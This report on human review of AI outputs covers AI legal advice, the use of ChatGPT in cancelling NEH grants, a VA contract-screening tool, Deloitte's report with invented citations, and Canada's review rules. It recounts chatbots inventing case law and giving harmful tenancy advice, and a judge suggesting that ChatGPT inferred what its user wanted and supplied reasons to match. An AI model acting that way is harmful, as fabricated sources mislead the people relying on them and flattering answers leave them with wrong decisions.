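The first person harmed by unreviewed AI legal advice may be the user. If Nippon Life's account is right, Dela Torre gave up lawyers who had told her the truth and spent more than a year on papers that could not get her what she wanted. Courts also hold self-represented litigants responsible for what they file. Pierga reports penalties of $10,000 in Missouri and $2,900 in Michigan over invented cases, although in January 2026 a federal appeals court declined to punish one such litigant and only reminded him and others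 that "accuracy and honesty matter".

A lawyer also owes her client loyalty and confidentiality, and can lose her licence for betraying either. An AI company owes its users no equivalent professional duty. *Designed to Cross* describes two federal rulings from 10 February 2026 on whether an opponent can see a person's AI conversations. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had made with the consumer version of Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman who represented herself. A user who still has a lawyer but consults a chatbot without the lawyer's knowledge looks more like Heppner than Warner.

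Even the law firms a chatbot recommends may need checking. The charity Blind Justice UK asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the best property solicitors in Doncaster. According to *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026), all three listed first a firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had penalised. For Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the SRA had closed seven months earlier. The chatbots could find disciplinary records when asked, but few people looking for a solicitor would think to ask.

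Bad filings also cost money for people who never chose to use AI. The complaint lists almost 90 documents across Dela Torre's two cases and puts Nippon Life's costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per document. A large insurer can afford that, but an individual facing as many documents from a neighbour or former partner might have to give in.

Courts also have to read what people file with AI's help. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. These figures show how widely people use AI, but not that it is overloading the courts. Detection software makes mistakes, some of those litigants would have filed something anyway, and a judge might read a clearer AI-written version faster. To show overload, a study would need to find that filings have become longer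 or more numerous, or that courts spend more hours on them.

### The case against it

Most people with a legal problem do not have a lawyer who could approve AI advice. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in its 2022 *Justice Gap* report that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Pierga reports that self-represented litigants accounted for half of new federal appeals in 2025.

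People are already turning to chatbots instead. In a British survey that So also reports, by the law reform charity Justice and the Administrative Fairness Lab, 16% of more than 1,400 people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot for help. One of them had pasted in her lawyer's email and asked for it in "normal person language". If an approval rule covered every legal question, a lawyer would have to approve even that explanation.

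The effect of requiring a lawyer's approval depends on how many people would get no answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a legal problem, and lawyers have time to approve 100 answers, so the other 900 people get nothing. If unreviewed answers would have helped 60% of those 900 and harmed 5%, the rule prevents 45 harms but also 540 benefits. It would be worth having only if the average harm was more than twelve times as large as the average benefit.

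The harm from bad AI advice about a £40 parking charge is almost certainly too small to justify requiring a lawyer's approval. It could easily be large enough for a tenant deciding whether to stop paying rent, because good advice might save her a few hundred pounds, while bad advice could lead to her losing her home. This supports requiring approval for advice on steps that are hard to undo, such as withholding rent, signing a settlement or abandoning an appeal, but not for legal questions in general.

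However, people can sometimes get good legal information without a chatbot. The Leeds tenant could have read Shelter's page on withholding rent, which was free, correct and written by people who knew the law. A rule that sent her there would not have harmed her. The access-to-justice argument is stronger for problems without a good public guide, or for people who cannot work out which guide applies to them.

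Dela Torre's case doesn't fit either argument well. Her lawyer answered within four days, and the court later agreed with him about the settlement, but she had no reason to believe him over ChatGPT.

### Do people prefer AI advice, and can they recognise it?

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 participants in total. People without legal training read legal advice written by lawyers or by a large language model, then said how willing they would be to act on it. Participants who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the AI's advice, and a second experiment replicated this result. Participants who knew the source were about as willing to follow the AI's advice as the lawyers'.

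In the third experiment, participants tried to tell the AI's advice from the lawyers'. They scored 0.59, only slightly better than chance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The AI's answers tended to use more complex language, while the lawyers' answers were longer and used simpler words. Some participants may have taken complexity as a sign of expertise.

The experiments measured participants' willingness to act on the advice, which is harmless if the advice is good. They did not test whether participants could spot a wrong answer. For the Leeds tenant, being able to do that matters more than knowing whether a machine wrote the answer. Participants also read finished texts, whereas Dela Torre had a conversation and could keep asking until she got the document she wanted. Still, the results make it doubtful that a "written by AI" label would have put either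 woman off.

There is much less evidence about what happens to users afterwards. The British survey counted people who asked a chatbot for help, and the audit of 23 chatbots did not follow any real users. A useful trial would give some tenants with repair problems a chatbot, others a chatbot whose answers an adviser approves, and the rest a good public guide. Six months later, researchers would check who had working heating, who was behind on rent and who still had a home. The trial would also need to count people who gave up while waiting for approval, because losing them is the main drawback of a review rule.

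### Approving the service instead of every answer

Some regulators have looked for a middle course between having lawyers approve every answer and having them approve none. In 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, an AI-based law firm that helps businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system drafts reminder letters, formal demands and court documents. Because the firm is regulated, named solicitors are accountable for its work, it must carry insurance, and clients can complain about it as they could about any other law firm.

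According to the SRA's announcement, Garfield needs the client's approval before each step. It also cannot propose case law, which removes the most obvious opportunity to invent a case. Client approval is useful because the client knows whether the customer has paid or disputed the invoice. It does not replace legal review, since she may not know whether the demand meets the court's requirements. The founders said at launch that they were checking every output themselves and hoped to move to checking samples as the firm grew. Sampling would let more errors through, but the cap on claims limits what most of them could cost.

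Utah has tried this approach with a wider range of services. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved providers can offer legal services that the ordinary rules forbid, including services from nonlawyers and software. Applicants explain their service, the court's innovation office assesses the risk, and approved providers report data on their work and on complaints. The office looks for harm to consumers who get a wrong or inappropriate legal result, fail to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy a service they don't need. One participant, Rasa, helps people find out whether they can clear their criminal records.

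The sandbox lets a regulator see how a service performs before deciding how much supervision it needs. Its weakness is that it relies on complaints. If the software wrongly tells a man that he cannot clear his record, he may never learn of the mistake and so have no reason to complain. A regulator could find such errors by having lawyers redo a random sample of cases, including some where the service told the user that nothing could be done.

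Courts have also built their own assistants. Pierga describes a chatbot for the federal court in northern New York that guides users through procedure, and another that Alaska's courts developed with the company LawDroid. A court's chatbot covers only one set of procedures, so it is much easier to test than a general model. But because a court must stay neutral between the parties, its chatbot can explain how to file a defence but not which one to choose.

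For narrow, common problems, a lawyer can approve templates and leave an AI system to choose one and fill in the facts. American licensing law can hinder even this. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, wrote a guide so that trained volunteers who are not lawyers could help people answer debt lawsuits on a one-page form. In 2022 it won a court order protecting the programme from the state's licensing law, but a federal appeals court set the order aside in September 2025 and sent the case back for the judge to apply a test more favourable to the state. If volunteers following an approved guide are at legal risk in New York, whoever offers a chatbot that does the same job might be too.

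England has no such obstacle for advice on repairs. An AI system could ask the Leeds tenant what is broken, when she told the landlord and whether she has received any notice, then fill in a template letter that a housing solicitor has approved. The system could still choose the wrong letter or record the wrong date, so it should show her the facts it used and ask her to confirm them. If she mentions a court hearing or says she has stopped paying rent, a template is not enough and the system should pass her to an adviser.

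## What review do AI recommendations about projects need?

A project recommendation is advice to fund, start, change or stop a piece of work. A housing solicitor can check a template letter against the law on repairs, but there is no statute that says whether a housing association should replace 300 boilers this year. Most of the company policies and automated-decision laws described earlier do not cover such advice unless it also includes a decision about an individual, so the organisation that asks for it usually has to design its own review.

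### Why these recommendations are hard to check

Competent people often disagree about which of two projects is better. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), graduate students with reviewing experience in the field compared AI-written research proposals with proposals derived from published papers. Three students judged each of 60 pairs. The majority preferred the AI's proposal 25 times and the paper-derived one 25 times, with ten ties. All three agreed in only 5% to 12% of cases, depending on what they were judging. Three people choosing at random between the first proposal, the second and a tie would agree about 11% of the time. A reviewer's disagreement with an AI recommendation about a project is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the recommendation is wrong.

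A funder that backs a weak project will see in a few years that it produced little, but a funder that rejects a strong project may never learn that it was strong. A system that recommends too many cancellations can therefore look successful for a long time, because the savings appear in the accounts at once and nobody records what the cancelled projects would have produced.

The AI may also lack the criteria that matter most. A legal research tool can look up the law, but an organisation's priorities may be recorded only in old minutes or known only to its trustees. Suppose the housing association asks which of its programmes saves the most money per pound spent. Unless someone tells it, the AI cannot take into account that the board has promised working heating by November, or that 40 of the 300 homes belong to people with lung disease, so its recommendation could be wrong even if its arithmetic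 is correct.

### How ChatGPT screened humanities grants

The best-documented failure is the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructed what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

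Before NEH funds a proposal, peer reviewers normally assess it, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens considers it, and the agency's chair decides. The agency rarely terminates a grant. One senior official could recall only a couple of terminations in about two decades, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes and grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related topics as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, took over the review. Neither had previously worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities projects.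 They relied on the short project descriptions in the staff's spreadsheet and did not open the applications or the earlier reviews.

Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that staff had rated "not applicable". According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he submitted 1,162 descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Each answer had to be under 120 characters, begin with "Yes" or "No", and give a reason. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

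"Relate at all" is a very low standard, as many of the answers illustrate. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the work would celebrate historic architecture and culture, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws because it would contribute to "understanding Roman history and law". For a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, it summarised the description and added "#DEI". McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to match. Nobody appears to have tested this, though it would have been easy to ask the question in neutral terms and see how many answers changed.

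Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to produce a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He and Cavanaugh then presumed that roughly 400 other grants from the Biden years were wasteful unless the projects fitted the new administration's priorities. The final list had 1,477 grants, and only about 40 survived, including the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. The list therefore came partly from ChatGPT's answers and partly from the staff ratings and the presumption against Biden-era grants.

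On 1 April, before the termination letters went out, NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, recommended sparing every grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. When lawyers later showed him some of them, he agreed that several made no sense. The letters carried his name, but he had not typed the signature, and Fox sent them from an address outside the agency's normal email system.

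McDonald had the knowledge to spot the errors, but in practice the power to correct them lay with Fox and Cavanaugh, who lacked that knowledge. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had read one of ChatGPT's rationales, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but no one examined them at the next step.

### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

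- The terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials cancelled grants over viewpoints they believed the projects expressed.
- They violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment. LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026) explains that the screening relied on classifications such as race, religion, sex and national origin.
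- They were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the officials' legal powers. Congress gave authority over NEH's grants to its chair and gave DOGE none.

*Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government argued the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced discretionary spending. The government also blamed ChatGPT for any viewpoint discrimination. Judge McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the test and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for fake citations in a brief.

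None of the three grounds depends on the use of AI. Officials who applied the same test by hand would have broken the same rules. More accurate answers would not have made the terminations lawful either, because McMahon held that what mattered was the attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, whether or not the classifications were coherent. Fox testified that ChatGPT had been right to connect DEI with a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. A reviewer who checked only whether ChatGPT had answered the question correctly might have agreed with him and approved the cancellation. To prevent it, she would have had to ask whether "relates to DEI" was a lawful reason to cancel a grant. The statute that created NEH directs it to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, so comparing the test with the statute would have revealed the conflict.

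The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to withdraw the notices. The government appealed on 6 July 2026 but must comply with the ruling in the meantime, according to ACLS, the scholarly association that led one of the two lawsuits. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* notes that NEH has begun restoring the grants. In a separate appeal, ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs are pursuing claims about offices and programmes that NEH closed (ACLS, 2026).

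### The Veterans Affairs contract list

Sahil Lavingia, who built an AI tool to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), expected other people to check its results. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and interviewed him. Lavingia is a software engineer who joined DOGE in March 2025 with no background in government or healthcare. The president had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia finished a first version of the tool on his second day. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", the label for those he thought the department could do without.

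The tool gave an AI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. According to a second ProPublica article, a line-by-line review of the prompts, OpenAI's models could handle more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then labeled the contract as munchable or not. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in public databases.

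The model had instructions to spare "direct patient care", but they did not cover what that care depends on. The model flagged the internet service for VA offices as several steps removed from patients. It labelled another contract "munchable" even though it had recorded every field as "not found". That contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

The $34 million figure is hard to recognize as an error in a single record, because a hospital contract could cost that much. A reviewer who sorted the whole list by value would see the same number about 1,100 times, adding up to more than $37 billion. Sorting would not reveal that the model had stopped reading after a few pages, because a recommendation based on the summary at the front of a contract looks the same as one based on the whole document.

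"I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica. He said that people reviewed every contract before it was cancelled and that VA staff had corrected the wrong values. The department's press secretary said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. It could not determine how many were cancelled because of the AI's advice, and many VA staff told it they could not see who made the final decisions.

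The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether the later review worked, but it does give reasons for concern. Before Lavingia arrived, VA staff who wanted to save a contract from an earlier DOGE list sometimes had only hours to respond, and one email limited them to 255 characters. If the same conditions applied to his list, a nurse manager would have had about two sentences to explain why a hospital needs working ceiling lifts. ProPublica also found that every clarification added to the prompt based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly.

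A tool's author can reasonably leave the final check to someone else, but he has to tell that person what they need to know. Lavingia could have added one sentence at the top of the list warning that the model had read only the opening pages.

### A consultant's invented sources

Review can also fail before a client receives a recommendation. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the IT system behind automatic welfare penalties. In October of that year, the Associated Press reported that the document cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI system to help produce the report.

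Both Deloitte and the department had a chance to check the references before publication. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that some of the references were invented. One was a book attributed to a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field, so he knew at once that something was wrong. A general editor would have had to look up the title.

The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. That may be true, since a consultant can base a recommendation on interviews and system tests and add academic references for background. But a client would want to know which evidence supports each recommendation. If a firm can delete a dozen sources without changing its conclusions, either the client paid for sources that the conclusions didn't depend on, or the conclusions should have changed and nobody reconsidered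 them. A consultant could avoid this doubt by listing the evidence for each recommendation separately, so that a reviewer can see which recommendations lose support if one item turns out to be false.

### A funder that checks the rejections

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds biomedical research, has used AI to reduce the number of grant proposals that reach its expert reviewers. Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) use it as a case study of scoring proposals before peer review in *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook written with 13 research funders. They say they do not advocate automated funding decisions.

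Staff of the foundation described the pilot in the journal *Data & Policy* in 2024. An algorithm looks for immature proposals and suggests removing them, but people check the suggestions before a proposal leaves the competition. Proposals the algorithm does not flag go on to ordinary peer review.

This arrangement puts human effort where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose a funder receives 700 proposals and the algorithm flags 100 as too weak, 15 of them wrongly. People read all 100 and can put the 15 back. If the algorithm also misses some weak proposals among the other 600, peer reviewers waste a few hours on them before rejecting them. At NEH, by contrast, a "Yes" from ChatGPT could add a grant to the cancellation list, and no later stage reliably removed grants from it.

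The design still has weaknesses. An algorithm that learns from a funder's past decisions will tend to favour proposals that resemble earlier winners, so an unusual idea is more likely to be among the 100. A reader who knows the algorithm has rejected a proposal may also look harder for its faults. The funder could measure this by mixing some unflagged proposals into the pile without telling the readers which are which. If they reject a proposal more often when it has a flag, the flag is influencing their judgement.

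### Responsible charge

Engineering already has a rule about who can take responsibility for a recommendation. In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal a design only if she was in "responsible charge" of it, broadly meaning she directly controlled and personally supervised the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the profession's main American association, holds that reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in developing them is not enough.

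That is a stricter standard than a review at the end of a process. An engineer who uses AI to design the pipework for the 300 boilers would have to choose the safety standards and the heating load, supply the survey data, and make the main design choices as they arise. By the time she sealed the drawings, she would already know what the AI had been asked to do. The acting chair of NEH, by contrast, had his name on letters about choices he had not controlled and had partly opposed.

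Being involved from the start may also make it harder for the engineer to see faults in a design she helped to shape, which is why large engineering projects often use an independent checker. Her seal also covers only the engineering. The housing association can rely on it for the safety of the new boilers, but not for whether boilers are a better use of the money than insulation. The nearest equivalent for that decision is a named manager who sets the criteria before anyone runs the AI, answers for the recommendation afterwards, and has someone outside the project check it.

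### How well does AI judge proposals?

If AI were much better than people at choosing between projects, human review might do more harm than good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark for proposals in AI safety research, is the most careful recent test of this. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five. Each researcher scored them alone, discussed disagreements with a partner, and then revised the scores.

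People found the task hard too. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers had discussed and said they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

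The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of 92, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. Nearly all of them scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well at other work does not guarantee good judgement about research proposals. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely a proposal addressed it.

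The wording of the prompt can affect an AI's verdict as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, caught only 5.4% of the weak proposals while passing all the strong ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak ones but passed only 74.4% of the strong ones. A manager who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether a large number of negative ones reflects an aggressive prompt or weak projects.

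Good writing is also a poor guide to a project's merit. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. In a blinded expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The study tested AI's skill at proposing research, not at judging it, but reviewers can still expect the prose to be the strongest part of an AI's case for a project.

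These tests all concern research proposals, where even experts struggle to predict what will work. AI may do much better when a project has a measurable goal, such as finding the cheapest way to heat 300 homes to a given temperature. But the results suggest that one human reviewer is a weak safeguard for an open-ended choice. Two people who judge the proposal separately and then discuss it should catch more mistakes, if only because one of them may have misread the proposal.

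### What the reviewer needs to see

The failures at NEH and the VA both happened because the next person received the output without the material needed to judge it. The legal tests of meaningful review require much the same material when a decision concerns an individual.

| Show the reviewer | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| The criteria, in the exact words given to the AI | NEH: nobody had defined "DEI", and "relate at all" set a very low bar |
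| The full source material, marked to show what the AI read | VA: the model saw only about 2,500 words of each contract |
| The alternatives, including carrying on as before | NEH: the lists offered only "cancel" and "keep" |
| The assumptions behind the recommendation | VA: staff would take over the work, although the department had a hiring freeze |

Suppose the housing association's programme will cost £900,000 in total over three years. The AI system misreads this as £900,000 a year, calculates a total of £2.7 million, and recommends spending the money on insulation instead. If the board receives a one-page summary, it will see a large number and a sensible argument. A finance officer with the contractor's price schedule can work out that the 300 boilers would cost £9,000 each at £2.7 million, but £3,000 each at £900,000, which she would recognise as a normal price.

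She can use the **criteria** to check whether the system answered the board's question. If the prompt asked only about savings, she can send the recommendation back and ask for one that also considers tenants' health. The prompt's exact wording matters because a paraphrase such as "we asked the AI to find the best option" would hide the omission.

**Alternatives** matter because an AI system that has to choose between two options will usually choose one, even if a third is better. For example, the association could replace the 80 oldest boilers this year and survey the rest. A reviewer can more easily suggest this if the recommendation includes the cost of each option and the reason for each rejection.

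A reviewer's own knowledge is most useful for checking the **assumptions**. The case for insulation might depend on the old boilers lasting another three years, which the association's repair team could quickly confirm or dismiss. At the VA, the tool flagged more than 500 contracts because it classified the work as easy for staff to take over. ProPublica reports that Lavingia acknowledged the department could not hire people to do it. A contract manager could have rejected many of those recommendations without reading the contracts if the list had included their assumptions.

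Reading full source material takes less time than the deadlines in these cases might suggest. At half an hour each, the 1,477 NEH grants would have taken about 740 hours, or just under two weeks for ten people. DOGE spent 22 days on the whole exercise. The VA would have needed more than 200 people to read all 76,000 contracts in a month, but it needed to read only the ones it was thinking of cancelling. At the same pace, six people could have read 2,000 flagged contracts in about a month.

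Reviewers also need to find out whether their past judgements were right. A funder can write down what it expects each approved project to achieve and check a year later. Rejected projects are harder to follow, but some find money elsewhere, and the funder can check on those for evidence that its own records don't contain. If it looks up 50 proposals that it turned down on an AI's advice and finds that 20 went ahead and did well, it has evidence that its screening is too strict.

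## How is a review gate set?

An organisation sets a review gate by deciding which outputs to hold for review, who reviews them, what the reviewer sees, what she may do, how long she has, what she records, and what happens if nobody acts. It must also decide how many outputs to hold, because a supervisor who spends the morning on harmless letters has less time for the one that could lead to a tenant losing her home.

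### Seven choices

Suppose an advice charity in Leeds uses AI to draft replies to tenants and wants a supervisor to approve the risky ones. It first needs a trigger that staff or software can apply without already knowing whether the draft is right. The charity could hold every draft in which the client mentions arrears, a notice or a court date, and every draft that recommends withholding money, signing an agreement or giving up a claim. This is better than a rule to hold "serious cases", which each adviser will read differently. The charity needs both conditions, because the tenant with the broken boiler mentioned no arrears, notice or court date but received advice that she could stop paying. It should also hold any draft that the software cannot classify.

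Staff can easily avoid a review trigger that covers only "recommendations" by calling the same text a summary. Canada's federal rules prevent this. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover any assessment, recommendation, score or summary that a system presents to an officer deciding a client's case, even if the officer makes the final decision. ISO/IEC's international standard *AI system impact assessment* (2025) has a clause on a similar task for whole systems, setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses.

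The charity then chooses the reviewer. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), recommends looking at a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Most employers think of the first two but more easily forget independence. For example, a supervisor whose appraisal depends on how many replies her team sends has a reason to approve them. The charity also needs a deputy, or replies will be held up whenever the supervisor is ill.

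The reviewer has to have more information than the AI was given. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises guidance from July 2025 that requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs. In Leeds, the reviewer therefore has to read the tenant's own message and her file. If the adviser forgot to tell the AI that the landlord had served notice, the draft may agree with its sources and still be wrong for her.

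A supervisor who can only approve or reject will probably let through some drafts that are nearly right. She should also be able to correct a draft, ask the client for a missing fact, or pass the case to a solicitor. A tired supervisor will also approve more than she should if approval takes one click and rejection takes a written explanation.

The charity can calculate the daily review time from its own numbers. If 60 drafts are held for review each day and a proper review takes eight minutes, the supervisor needs eight hours and can do nothing else. The charity should narrow the trigger or train a second supervisor before launch. Otherwise she will rush the reviews to keep up.

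The supervisor's record should hold the draft, the final text, the reason for any change and the AI system's version. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that departments document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. If the supervisor corrects the arrears threshold in nine drafts in one week, somebody should fix the source the AI is using.

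Finally, the charity must decide what happens to a draft that nobody has reviewed by the end of the day. The software can hold it, release it or send it to someone else. Holding it is sensible when a tenant asks whether to withhold rent, because she can keep paying while she waits. If a tenant has a hearing the next morning, her draft should go to the deputy at once. The EDPS (2026), the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, calls for "fail-safe" oversight where the risk to people is high. One way to find the safe default is to ask which outcome the organisation could most easily undo. For example, if an AI recommends cancelling a grant and nobody responds, the grant should continue.

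### How Canada sets the level of review

A government with many systems needs a rule for how strict each review gate should be. Canada's federal departments have had one since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels and sets requirements for each. The government last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the changes, according to Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*.

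A department begins with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 safeguard questions, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact on people and the data. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The resulting score, as a share of the 169 points, determines the system's level. The department answers the questions at the start of design and again before launch, then publishes the result.

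| Level | Risk score | Typical effects of a decision | Peer review before launch | Human role in each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert; one report | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse | At least one expert; one report | People take part at set points, and a person makes the final decision |
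| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | At least two experts; two independent reports | As for Level III |

The last column follows the directive's April 2023 wording. The 2024 proposal kept the same division and added detail. At the two lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system. At the two higher levels, they would review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The final amendments number their sections differently from the proposal, so a department should take its exact duties from the directive itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper from November, still describes a human making the final decision at the top two levels, but it cites the 2023 version. According to the current questionnaire, human involvement increases with the level.

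Peer review and human involvement catch different problems. Peer reviewers examine the whole system once, before launch, and might discover that it works badly for people with irregular incomes. An officer examining one claimant's case might notice that a payslip is missing.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* expects reviewers to have at least five years of relevant work experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, such as earlier work on the system, and the guide warns against two departments reviewing each other's projects. The department publishes the report or a plain-language summary before launch. A system cannot launch without a review, but the department can reject the reviewers' recommendations if it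 gives reasons, so a critical review does not necessarily prevent a launch.

Oddly, a single safeguard point can determine whether an officer must make the final decision. Suppose a benefits system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. With 61 safeguard points it stays there, and an officer must make every final decision. With 62 it passes the 80% mark, its risk score falls to about 45%, and at Level II it may make decisions without an officer. The extra point could come from a question about consultation or privacy. Better consultation is welcome, but it does not reduce the harm to a claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit.

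Impact on people accounts for at most 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for data. A system that scored the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere would therefore be rated Level II, although a system with such serious effects would almost certainly score points in other areas too. A more practical concern is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they cannot answer, so not knowing about a risk makes the system look safer. World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores from such tools can create new risks if they are wrong or misread, especially when users lack documentation and guidance.

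Peer reviewers can catch an underestimate because their first task is to check the department's answers and confirm the level. But a system that a department wrongly places in Level I gets no peer review. Publishing the answers helps a little, since outsiders can then challenge them.

### What is one review worth?

Canada's levels rank systems by risk without asking whether a particular review does more good than harm. A simple formula can estimate that. Reviewing an output can end in four ways:

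- The output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, which avoids a loss.
- The output is wrong and she misses it, so the loss happens as it would have without her.
- The output is correct and she leaves it alone, so nothing changes.
- The output is correct and she wrongly changes it, which causes a loss.

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error. The first case then has a probability of *p·d*, and it saves *L*, the loss from a wrong output. Let *f* be the chance that she wrongly changes a correct output. The fourth case has a probability of *(1 − p)·f* and costs *M*. The second and third cases add nothing. Every review also costs *c*, which covers her time and any harm from the delay. The average value of one review is therefore:

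V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

Suppose a supervisor reviews drafts of advice where a mistake could lead to a tenant losing her home. If 2% of drafts are wrong, the supervisor catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs £20,000 on average, review avoids £240 of losses per draft. If the supervisor also wrongly changes 1% of the correct drafts, at a loss of £2,000 each, those changes cost about £20 per draft. Each review costs £40, so its net value is about £180.

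Now suppose the drafts are about parking charges, where an error costs £500 and a wrongly changed answer costs £50. With everything else the same, each review saves £6 and costs about £40.50, so the charity loses roughly £34 per review. It would do better to spend the supervisor's time on housing.

Out of 1,000 drafts, 20 are wrong. The supervisor catches 12 of these and misses 8, but she also introduces errors into about 10 of the 980 correct drafts, so about 18 are wrong after review. The residual error, meaning the share of outputs that are still wrong after review, is therefore 1.8%, only slightly below the original 2%. In the housing example, the review is still worth about £180,000 in total, because the 12 errors she corrected would have cost ten times as much each as the 10 she introduced. If both kinds of error cost the same, the £40,000 spent on review would do very little good.

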